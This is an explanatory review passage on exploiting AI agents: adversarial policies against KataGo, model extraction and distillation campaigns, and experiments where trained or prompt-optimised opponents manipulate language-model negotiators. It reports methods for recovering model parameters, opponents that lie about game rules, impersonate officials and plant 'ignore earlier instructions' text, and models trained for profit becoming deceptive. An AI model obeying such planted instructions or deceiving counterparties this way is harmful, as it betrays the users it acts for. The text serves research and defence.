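Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training an agent against a population of opponents protects it from newly trained adversaries. In two small simulated games, adversaries needed more training steps to exploit such an agent, and larger populations gave more protection. Attacks were still possible, however, and both games were much simpler than Go.

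In Go, the main obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find attacks. Each adversary in the nine-round experiment took an average of 568 V100-days. A hundred would take about 57,000, more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network. Even then, the adversaries might all be variations on the ring, as the nine were. Tseng and colleagues therefore call for attack methods that need less compute and produce more varied adversaries. Samvelyan describes a related approach, MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the environment together so that an agent also practises in varied surroundings.

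Researchers have also trained attackers and defenders together to protect language models from *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested one such defender with three published attack methods that, unlike a fixed list of old prompts, adapt to the model they are attacking. These methods succeeded in 45 to 62% of attempts against the original model. Against the defended model, the two that write readable prompts succeeded in 7% and 10% of attempts, and the third in 25%. Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so a 7% success rate does not stop a persistent attacker.

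### Defences with a proof

A proof of an agent's robustness could end the cycle of attack and repair. The exact calculation of Cepheus's exploitability is effectively such a proof for heads-up limit poker, but Go is much further from having one. Wu told Go Magic that researchers had rigorously solved Go only on boards of about five by five, and that a proof for seven by seven was probably beyond existing computers.

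For neural networks in general, *certified* defences offer a more limited guarantee, a proof that the network's output will stay the same for every input change smaller than some size ε. This suits the tampering attacks described earlier, but not adversarial policies. An opponent that builds a ring changes dozens of points on the board, and the best move changes with them. The guarantee would have to cover whole sequences of play, and proving that is close to solving the game.

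*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, even against the attacks that certificates address. It also describes a pattern in uncertified defences that closely resembles the history of KataGo. Defenders respond to specific attacks with defences that usually give little resistance to other kinds, and an attacker needs only one undefended route.

### Is an agent safer if it keeps learning?

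All the opponents described so far trained against a frozen target. An agent that keeps changing should be harder to study, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while an attacker is still learning. They did not test such a defence, but one of their adversaries did train against 17 successive KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, switching to newer ones as they appeared. Routine updates gave little protection against this adversary, which kept beating new releases until Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training data.

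An agent could instead learn from each round of play. Theorists measure such an agent by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned if used in every round. In symbols, if the opponent plays aₜ and the agent plays bₜ in round t, and u is the agent's payoff,

regret after T rounds = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means the agent's average payoff can't stay below its minimax value. With n actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, a standard algorithm can keep its expected regret over T rounds below about √(2T ln n). For 10,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors, this bound is about 148 points. A frozen agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each,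 would lose about 2,500 points over the same number of rounds to an opponent that always plays paper.

This protection is strong in a game with three actions and short rounds. It is much weaker in Go, where a "single action" would have to be a complete plan for playing the game. There are so many possible plans that the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic number of games.

A learning agent can also be exploited when its interests partly coincide with its opponent's. In the game of Chicken described earlier, an opponent that always stays on course leads a no-regret learner to swerve, and earns close to 7 a round instead of the 4.67 it would average in the mixed equilibrium. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows more generally that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least its *Stackelberg value* against a no-regret learner.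 This is what it would get by publicly committing to the best possible policy and letting the other player respond. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent can't do better than that in the long run.

With three or more actions, it sometimes can. Many common no-regret algorithms nearly always choose whichever action would have earned the most so far, and an opponent can plan its moves to exploit this. In the example game below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

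| Opponent plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value here is zero. Suppose it plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. During the first half the learner settles on Left, which accumulates 50 points. Once the opponent switches to Down, Left loses a point a round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down, but it lost 500 points in the first half and needs the entire second half to recover them. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 points in each, for an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

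The learner ends with a total of zero, and playing any single action throughout would not have earned more, so it has no regret by the usual measure. A stricter measure, *swap regret*, compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. Here, the learner would have earned 450 more points by playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that an opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. Such a learner would still swerve in Chicken against an opponent that never does, because swerving is the best reply.

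## What can an opponent learn by copying the agent?

The opponents that beat KataGo and the simulated robots practised against the target itself, as often as their designers wished. An agent that runs only on a company's servers is harder to practise against, because the company usually charges for every request, limits how many a customer can send, and may watch for unusual use. Wang and colleagues' adversary played about a million games. If KataGo made 100 moves in each, the adversary needed about 100 million replies, in addition to the many times it queried KataGo's network before making its own moves.

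A copy of the agent on the opponent's own computers would remove most of these limits, and the agent's developer couldn't see the opponent practising against it. But the opponent first has to collect enough of the real agent's behaviour to build the copy.

An opponent of a language-model agent may not need to build a copy, because it can often pay to use the same model. It would still lack the instructions, tools and private information that the other party gave its agent. The model's provider would also charge for practice runs and could observe them.

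### Parameters, behaviour and capabilities

People use phrases such as "stealing a model" for three different activities. *Parameter recovery* means working out the target network's weights. *Imitation* means training another model to act as the target does, whether or not their weights match. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers, usually to make it better at tasks such as coding. Researchers call attempts to recover either parameters or behaviour from a model's answers *model extraction*.

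*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copy. A copy has *accuracy* if it performs as well as the target on some kind of task. It has *fidelity* if it gives nearly the same output as the target for every valid input. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) points out that fidelity includes reproducing the target's wrong answers. An opponent looking for weaknesses needs the copy to reproduce those wrong answers, though a company building a rival product would prefer to leave them out.

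A copy can match the agent's average score without matching its moves. The agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, averages zero against an opponent that mixes the three moves evenly. Every other policy also averages zero against that opponent, so any policy would count as an accurate copy if judged by that score. But an opponent that practised against a copy favouring paper would learn to play scissors, and would then lose an average of 0.25 points a round to the real agent.

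A useful copy can still be imperfect. Suppose the copy plays rock 45% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 25%. The best response to it is still to play paper every time, which earns the full 0.25 from the real agent. More generally, suppose that every opponent's average earnings against the copy π̂ are within ε of its earnings against the real target π. Let σ̂ be the best response to the copy and σ* the best response to the target. Then

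u(σ̂, π) ≥ u(σ̂, π̂) − ε ≥ u(σ*, π̂) − ε ≥ u(σ*, π) − 2ε.

An opponent that practises on the copy therefore earns at most 2ε less than it could by practising on the agent itself. In the example, ε is 0.10, so the inequality guarantees only 0.05 points a round, although the opponent actually earns 0.25.

The difficult condition is that the copy must be close for *every* opponent. Adversarial policies win by creating situations that seldom arise otherwise, and a copy trained on ordinary behaviour has few examples of what the target does there. *Imitating Opponent to Win* gives a related bound for longer games. If the target's action probabilities shift by at most δ in every state (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the most an adversary can earn falls by at most

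γ · √(2 ln 2) · M · √δ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible gap between the two players' rewards in one step. With γ = 0.99, the total can't fall by more than 200M in any case, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.0003. Few copies learned from observation will be that close. Whether practice against a rougher copy works is therefore a question for experiments.

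### Recovering parameters

Simple models give up their parameters easily. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models in their own accounts as stand-ins for other people's. Some of these were logistic regressions, which estimate the probability *p* of an outcome from a list *x* of *d* input numbers:

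p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)), which rearranges to ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The unknowns are the *d* weights in *w* and the constant β. Each answer from the service gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. The team reported copying four models from the two services, including decision trees. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and between 70 seconds and 35 minutes, and matched the original on every input tested.

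The method relies on the service returning its exact confidence in each answer. When the service returned only the answer, the team could still produce copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Tramèr and colleagues also described an early version of the surrogate problem, in which someone who has copied a spam or malware filter can use the copy to learn how to get past the real one.

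Language models are much harder to recover. Most earlier methods for neural networks depended on making tiny changes to numerical inputs, which is impractical when the input is text. Language models also contain components those methods cannot handle and are orders of magnitude larger than any network previously extracted. Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

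That layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for each word piece in the model's vocabulary. Since *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary independently. If someone collects more than *h* lists of scores from different prompts, only *h* of the lists will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true internal width. The same lists determine the layer's weights, apart from a transformation that outsiders can't fully determine.

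Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for each of the two models. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

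"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reported the first precise recovery of any parameters from a commercial language model. It recovered one layer and the width of the network. This is of little direct use to an opponent, who can't practise against a single layer and learns almost nothing from the width about how an agent bids or negotiates.

### Imitating a policy from its actions

An opponent doesn't need the target's weights if it can train a model that acts the same way. Chen and colleagues tried this with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They assumed that the opponent could run the target in its usual environment and see each situation and the action the target chose, but not the target's confidence or anything about its design.

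Their method first identifies the algorithm that probably trained the target. They trained 50 agents with each of five common algorithms and taught a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. In Cart-Pole, a simple task in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, the classifier was correct 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The copier then trains two networks, taking the identified algorithm's family into account. One learns to imitate the target, and the other learns to distinguish the imitation's behaviour from the target's. Training them against each other brings the imitation closer to the target.

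In Cart-Pole, the best copies earned as much reward as their targets. For a target trained with PPO, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the target's in 97% of states. A separately trained agent using the same algorithm often behaved quite differently from the target, so a rival agent of similar skill may be a poor surrogate even if it learned the same task in the same way. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since a PPO copy of a target trained with another algorithm, ACER, never matched the target's reward.

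Chen and colleagues estimated that imitating an agent takes about as much effort as training a new one from scratch, so the advantage of copying is a closer match to the original agent. The 97% figure comes from a task with only two possible actions, so it is not evidence of how closely anyone could imitate a language-model agent negotiating a contract.

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had earlier measured how much an attacker needs to observe. They built copies of three Cart-Pole agents from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observed steps. They then looked for small input changes that would alter a copy's action and checked whether those changes also altered the real agent's action. The table gives the average number of successes per 500-step episode.

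| Target's training algorithm | Copy from 5,000 steps | Copy from 2,500 steps | Copy from 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

More observation helped in every case, though the amount needed varied a lot between agents. In a separate test, Behzadan and Hsu trained an attacker to decide when to interfere, using the copy's estimates to identify the worst action in each situation. The targets lost an average of at least 477 of a possible 500 points, even when the copies were made from 1,000 steps. The copies had not trained long enough to become good at Cart-Pole, so a copy may be useful without matching its target's skill. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed in this test that every attempt at interference succeeded. Their attackers also tampered with the target's observations, which an ordinary opponent cannot do.

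### Joining imitation to the training of an opponent

*Imitating Opponent to Win* tested imitation with real opponents, in the robot contests that Gleave and colleagues used. While the adversary practises against the target, an *imitator* learns from the same games to predict the target's next action. The adversary receives this prediction along with its usual observations. In a second version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, so it becomes a tougher version of the target.

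The table shows the adversary's wins in 1,000 games. Guo and colleagues' method is the fairest comparison because it trains the adversary with the same objective but no imitator.

| Game | 2019 method | Guo and colleagues' method | With imitator | With tougher imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
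| Sumo Ants | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Imitation doubled the adversary's wins in Sumo Humans, helped a little in Kick and Defend, and did not help in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, all the methods mostly produced draws or losses. Results in these games vary widely between training runs, so differences of a few points are weak evidence, but the gain in Sumo Humans is much too large to dismiss as noise.

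Another test supports the idea that prediction caused that gain. When the researchers hid the target from the adversary in Sumo Humans, the adversary without an imitator won 1% of games instead of 36%. The adversary that still received an imitator's predictions won 69%, almost as many as before. In Kick and Defend, hiding the target didn't change any adversary's results, so those adversaries were probably winning without reacting to the target.

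The opponents in these experiments practiced against the real target as well as using the imitator, so the results don't show how well an opponent would do if it trained only against a private copy. Earlier results on transfer are mixed. Guo and colleagues' adversary usually beat a better runner than the one it had trained against, but the ring adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat the vision transformer without further training. A deliberate imitation should resemble its target more closely than two separately trained agents resemble each other, which gives some reason to expect better transfer.

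### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Companies have collected outputs from deployed language models on a far larger scale than these experiments did. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on coding, using software tools, and reasoning through long tasks.

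That was in February. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
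| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a company can collect a model's responses without sending the prompts itself. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers, probably without those customers' knowledge.

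The counts overstate how many examples were available to imitate. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and several companies had Claude grade other models' answers or help with their research.

Other American developers have complained of the same practice. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of such threats in 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named StepFun and five companies that were also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies said that the campaigns had drawn on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

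These accounts come from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, including some that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, but outsiders can't check the underlying logs. Its accounts of the campaigns include no response from the companies. China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

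If the counts are even roughly right, outsiders can collect a deployed model's responses in very large numbers. Alibaba's exchanges alone outnumber the 100 million replies roughly estimated for the Go adversary. But Anthropic and the agencies say the purpose was to build rival models, and in its accounts, Anthropic doesn't mention anyone using a copy of Claude to train an opponent against Claude.

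The resulting models may also be poor surrogates. The agencies list twelve models from four American developers as sources for DeepSeek's training data, and a model trained on such a mixture is not a faithful copy of any one of them. An opponent can learn little from Claude's answers to coding problems about how it would bid in an auction. The opponent would need records of the target's strategic choices, preferably in the unusual situations the opponent planned to create.

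An opponent would also need to copy the right version of the agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The release gave MiniMax a better model to learn from, but a new release could leave someone preparing a counter-policy with a copy that no longer matches the deployed agent.

### Is distillation theft?

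Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. The distillers collected answers of the kind that Anthropic sells, not Claude's weights. This breached Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic also says that some of the networks supplying access used stolen payment cards and login details. Using stolen cards and logins would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable, but it doesn't settle whether training on another company's outputs is itself theft.

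Fortune (2026) compared the accusations with Anthropic's own dispute with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The comparison is awkward for a company complaining that others have trained on its material without permission, but it isn't evidence for or against what Anthropic alleges the Chinese companies did.

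Anthropic argues that distillation is a security problem mainly because a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking without the original's safeguards, and because distillation undermines export controls on advanced chips. The law and policy site Just Security has called for escalating sanctions and trade restrictions on the companies responsible, arguing that the industry's technical defences have not been enough.

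### Defences and their costs

A provider can make copying harder by revealing less. Leaving out confidence values multiplied the number of queries Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a model, but it also hides from honest customers when a prediction is uncertain. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before replying, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model but also shows less to customers who want to check how Claude reached an answer. New accounts on Claude's API also can't change the instructions, tools or messages that come before its reasoning in a longer conversation, although some developers may have ordinary reasons to do so.

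Providers can also try to detect and block harvesting. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and asks some customers to verify their identity, banning those who fail. It has shared technical information about the campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so that they can connect activity that looks harmless on any one service. The three U.S. agencies also recommended such sharing. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), described the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up Claude's written reasoning.

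This protection harms some honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) put the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, but added that Anthropic may still charge for a legitimate request that it blocks. If the rate applies to individual requests, a business sending 50,000 a day could have up to 50 wrongly blocked. The U.S. agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer might then receive worse answers without knowing it, which could do more harm than an open refusal.

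Stronger protection on one model can lead distillers to copy another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. An opponent preparing for a particular agent has less freedom to switch, because a different model may not share the agent's weaknesses.

Hiding an agent's reasoning gives less protection against an opponent who copies the agent, because the opponent mainly needs to know what the agent does. An agent can't play without showing its moves or negotiate without making offers. Behzadan and Hsu therefore suggested making the agent less predictable by having it choose at random among actions whose estimated value is within a set margin of the best. They did not test the idea, and the losses could add up. With a margin of 0.1 points per decision,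 an agent could give up to 10 points over 100 decisions. Chen and colleagues also proposed more randomness and expected a trade-off between security and usefulness.

Adding randomness only to confuse a copier may not hide much. An opponent who watches an agent play 100 independent rounds of rock, paper, scissors can estimate how often it plays rock to within about five percentage points, which is usually enough to detect a strong preference. If the agent plays each move equally often, even a perfect copy gives the opponent nothing to exploit. In more complex games, where developers can't compute a policy that can't be exploited, making the agent hard to copy may delay an opponent but doesn't remove the agent's weaknesses.

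## Can trained counterparties exploit language-model agents?

Several research groups have prepared opponents against language-model agents, mostly in simulated bargaining, where results are easy to score. Each party to a sale has a limit, the lowest price the seller should accept or the highest the buyer should pay. A party's *surplus* is how much better the agreed price is for it than its limit. An agent that accepts a negative surplus has made a mistake, because refusing the deal would have left it with a surplus of zero.

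Crude tactics worked on early models. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that an agent could earn significantly more by pretending to be desperate or by insulting the other side. But an untrained language model is a weak opponent, even when it knows what the other side values. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents their negotiating partner's preferences. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

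In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap household goods. When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got more of the surplus. With GPT-5.5, the seller got 41% of the surplus when only the seller knew the other side's limit, and 67% when only the buyer did. The uninformed side opened with bolder offers, and the informed side conceded more. An agent that does well against these informed opponents may do much worse against one that has learned to exploit what it knows.

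### An opponent selected only for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested six fixed models in four games, always with GPT-5.2 as the opponent. They used a search program to rewrite the instructions GPT-5.2 received before each game, and did not retrain the model itself. The program kept a pool of up to four prompts, wrote three variants of each, had every variant play against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. After five rounds it had tried at most 60 variants. It selected prompts only by the opponent's average profit. Nobody gave it examples of attacks or judged whether a tactic was fair. The researchers call this *profit-driven red teaming*, where red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

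Each game lasted at most ten turns, and the players could send messages.

| Game | What the players do | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | Agree how to split 100 points | Each player pays a cost of 30 if they agree |
| First-price auction | Submit one sealed bid each; the higher bidder wins and pays its bid | 30 to each bidder |
| Bilateral trade | Agree a price for a day's use of a computer chip | 80 to the buyer; costs the seller 40 |
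| Public project | Commit money in private; the project goes ahead if the total reaches 100 | 70 to each player |

In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 points. If they agree on a split, 30 points are deducted from each player's share; if they don't, both get zero. An even split therefore leaves each player with 20 points, about what the opponents earned before the search. After the search, the opponent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, earned 65 points in all 20 evaluation games. It kept 95 points before the deduction, and the target accepted the other 5, ending with −25.

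| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Opponent's gain | Target after search | Target with added prompt rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
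| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

The published confidence intervals for the opponents' gains are mislabeled. The interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from 65.0 to 65.0, but the gain was 44.5, so the interval must describe the opponent's final surplus. The gains are still large compared with the variation between games.

GPT-5.2's figures also look inconsistent, since 39.10 and −13.10 don't add up to 40. They would fit if seven of the 20 games ended without a deal, because 13/20 × 40 = 26 = 39.10 − 13.10. A mix of deals and failed negotiations would also explain why the interval around 39.10 is unusually wide. If so, GPT-5.2 avoided a deal in about a third of its games and lost about 20 points in each of the others. GPT-5.2 was the hardest to exploit as measured by the opponent's gain, but Kimi-K2 lost far less. Both results are possible because the game isn't zero-sum.

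The optimised opponents earned more than the original ones against every target in the other three games too. GPT-OSS-120B's opponent won every auction and paid less than 1 point on average for an item worth 30. In the public project, the same target always covered the whole cost of 100 for a benefit of 70. When the targets were sellers, five of the six faced buyers whose average surplus exceeded the 40 points available, so those targets must sometimes have sold below cost. The sixth, GPT-5.2, faced buyers who averaged 36.75, which left it at most 3.25 points on average.

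These gains are lower bounds on what an opponent could earn, and the search that produced them was tiny compared with the million games the Go adversary played. GPT-5.2 could already negotiate and deceive, so the search only had to find which approach worked on each target. It's unclear how specific the prompts were to their targets, because the results don't show how an opponent prepared for one model would do against another.

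### Lies about the rules

Wang, Politi and colleagues sorted the opponents' messages into 21 groups by similarity and had a language model label each group. Some tactics were ordinary hard bargaining, such as making an extreme opening offer, claiming to be in a hurry or asking for the other side's limit. In others, opponents lied about the game by misdescribing how the payoffs worked, posing as officials who could penalise the target, or inventing technical reasons why the target had to accept a bad outcome. In the auction, some opponents proposed that both sides bid modestly, but then bid higher themselves. A few groups consisted of fair offers.

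The researchers conclude that the opponents did not rely mainly on *prompt injection*, which means redirecting an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. But four of the 21 groups, one in each game, have labels that refer to planted instructions, and examples from several other groups also tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. This makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from poor bargaining and how much from obeying the opponent. Either way, the targets had the real rules in their prompts and could have checked the opponents' claims against them.

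### Familiar pressure and strange arguments

Human testers tend to try manipulation that works on people. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for tactics that testers would be unlikely to think of. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to negotiation, into about 12 bargaining strategies, roughly 30,000 in all. A buyer then tried these strategies in a simulated market for coffee beans.

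The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefited both. Selling all ten beans for the buyer's $30 would leave the seller $10 worse off than making no deal. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 without the special strategies, neither side took a loss. With the strategies, GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

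The sellers coped well with familiar tactics, including extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. They held their price, made a counter-offer or identified the tactic in their reasoning. The strategies that succeeded used fabrications such as invented treaties, imaginary emergencies and made-up limits on what the buyer's software could pay. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training prepares models for manipulation that would work on people, so they have not learned how to respond to claims a person would laugh at. They did not test this explanation directly, but it resembles the one for KataGo's trouble with rings, which rarely appeared in its training games.

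A loss rate of 0.5% understates the risk from an opponent that can practise, because it is an average over 30,000 strategies that nobody had selected for success against GPT-5.1. If each ran once, about 150 would have produced a loss, and an opponent could keep those and discard the rest. How much this would help depends on how often a strategy that worked once would work again. Huang and colleagues describe the successful strategies as reliable but give only the overall rates.

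The two studies seem to disagree about appeals to authority, which failed in Microsoft's market but were among the tactics that Wang, Politi and colleagues' search kept, possibly because the search could refine its wording over five rounds. Its false officials also made specific claims about the rules or the scoring, similar to the made-up technical limits that worked on Microsoft's sellers.

### Prompt rules drawn from past losses

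Wang, Politi and colleagues also used the lost games to protect the targets. For each target, they collected the games in which it ended below zero or, in the auction, those in which the opponent earned at least 25. The target model read these games and wrote a short list of general lessons, which the researchers added to the start of its prompt without changing anything else.

With the rules in place, every target's average surplus in the bargaining game was positive, as the last column of the table shows. The averages were also positive in the trade and public-project games, and no opponent earned 25 or more in an auction. The rules are a simple defence that anyone who deploys an agent can apply without access to its weights. The bargaining targets mostly stopped taking large losses, but they still earned only between 1.55 and 9.30, compared with 20 from an even split.

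The main test also reused the opponents from the lost games. In Go, defended programs beat the adversaries they had trained against but then lost to new ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues report preliminary tests that repeated the search against targets with the added rules. The targets still did well in most settings, but in a minority they needed more rounds of attack and repair.

Huang and colleagues point out that rules written by people cover only the manipulation their writers can imagine. Rules drawn from an automated search are limited instead to the tactics the search has found.

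### Small models trained against larger ones

Reinforcement learning changes the opponent's weights instead of its prompt, and it can train a small model to exploit a larger one effectively. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested this in a game about dividing ten coins. Each round, both players privately draw rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

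Honest players do best by giving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. That produces 100 points a round, or 50 per player on average. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. A player who tells the truth and takes the coins only when it has the winning hand is easy to exploit.

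Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 against a frozen copy of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outperform the larger one, and its lead kept growing. One of its tactics was to misstate which hand had won and tell the larger model to ask for less, which the larger model accepted. The result held on average over three training runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a closed OpenAI model, had a similar outcome.

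Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, and a model that spent longer on each reply might notice that scissors don't beat rock. But *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 negotiation games and 30 models, found that letting models compute for longer did not reliably improve their bargaining.

In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training for profit made sellers tougher and less honest. The sellers and buyers both started as Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and only the sellers were trained. In each round, both sides named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. One of the two training methods moved the price in the seller's favour by 47% of the available surplus. This put the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on a typical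 deal. The buyer could have avoided these losses by never bidding more than the goods were worth to it.

The reward counted only profit, but the trained sellers' honesty, as judged by GPT-5.2, fell by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Trained buyers also became less honest, and in one test their price advantage almost disappeared without messages. Sellers kept theirs without messages, but the share of deals they closed fell from 63% to 2.5%.

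### When training mostly produces a better negotiator

Practising against a fixed model doesn't always teach an opponent to exploit it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. The models then practised against a fixed frontier model by reinforcement learning, which recovered the lost deals but gave up some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish walking away for good reason from accepting a bad deal. An opponent can learn to exploit a target only if its training reward reflects what the opponent could take.

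In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) test more recent targets and more complicated deals. They trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes to sell contracts with seven to ten terms, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The score was the seller's utility, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for failing to agree.

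At the standard training rate, the gain over an untrained seller ranged from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. A faster rate raised the smaller models' gains to as much as 0.089. The gains were modest but carried over to unfamiliar buyers, including one from a different company than the practice buyers.

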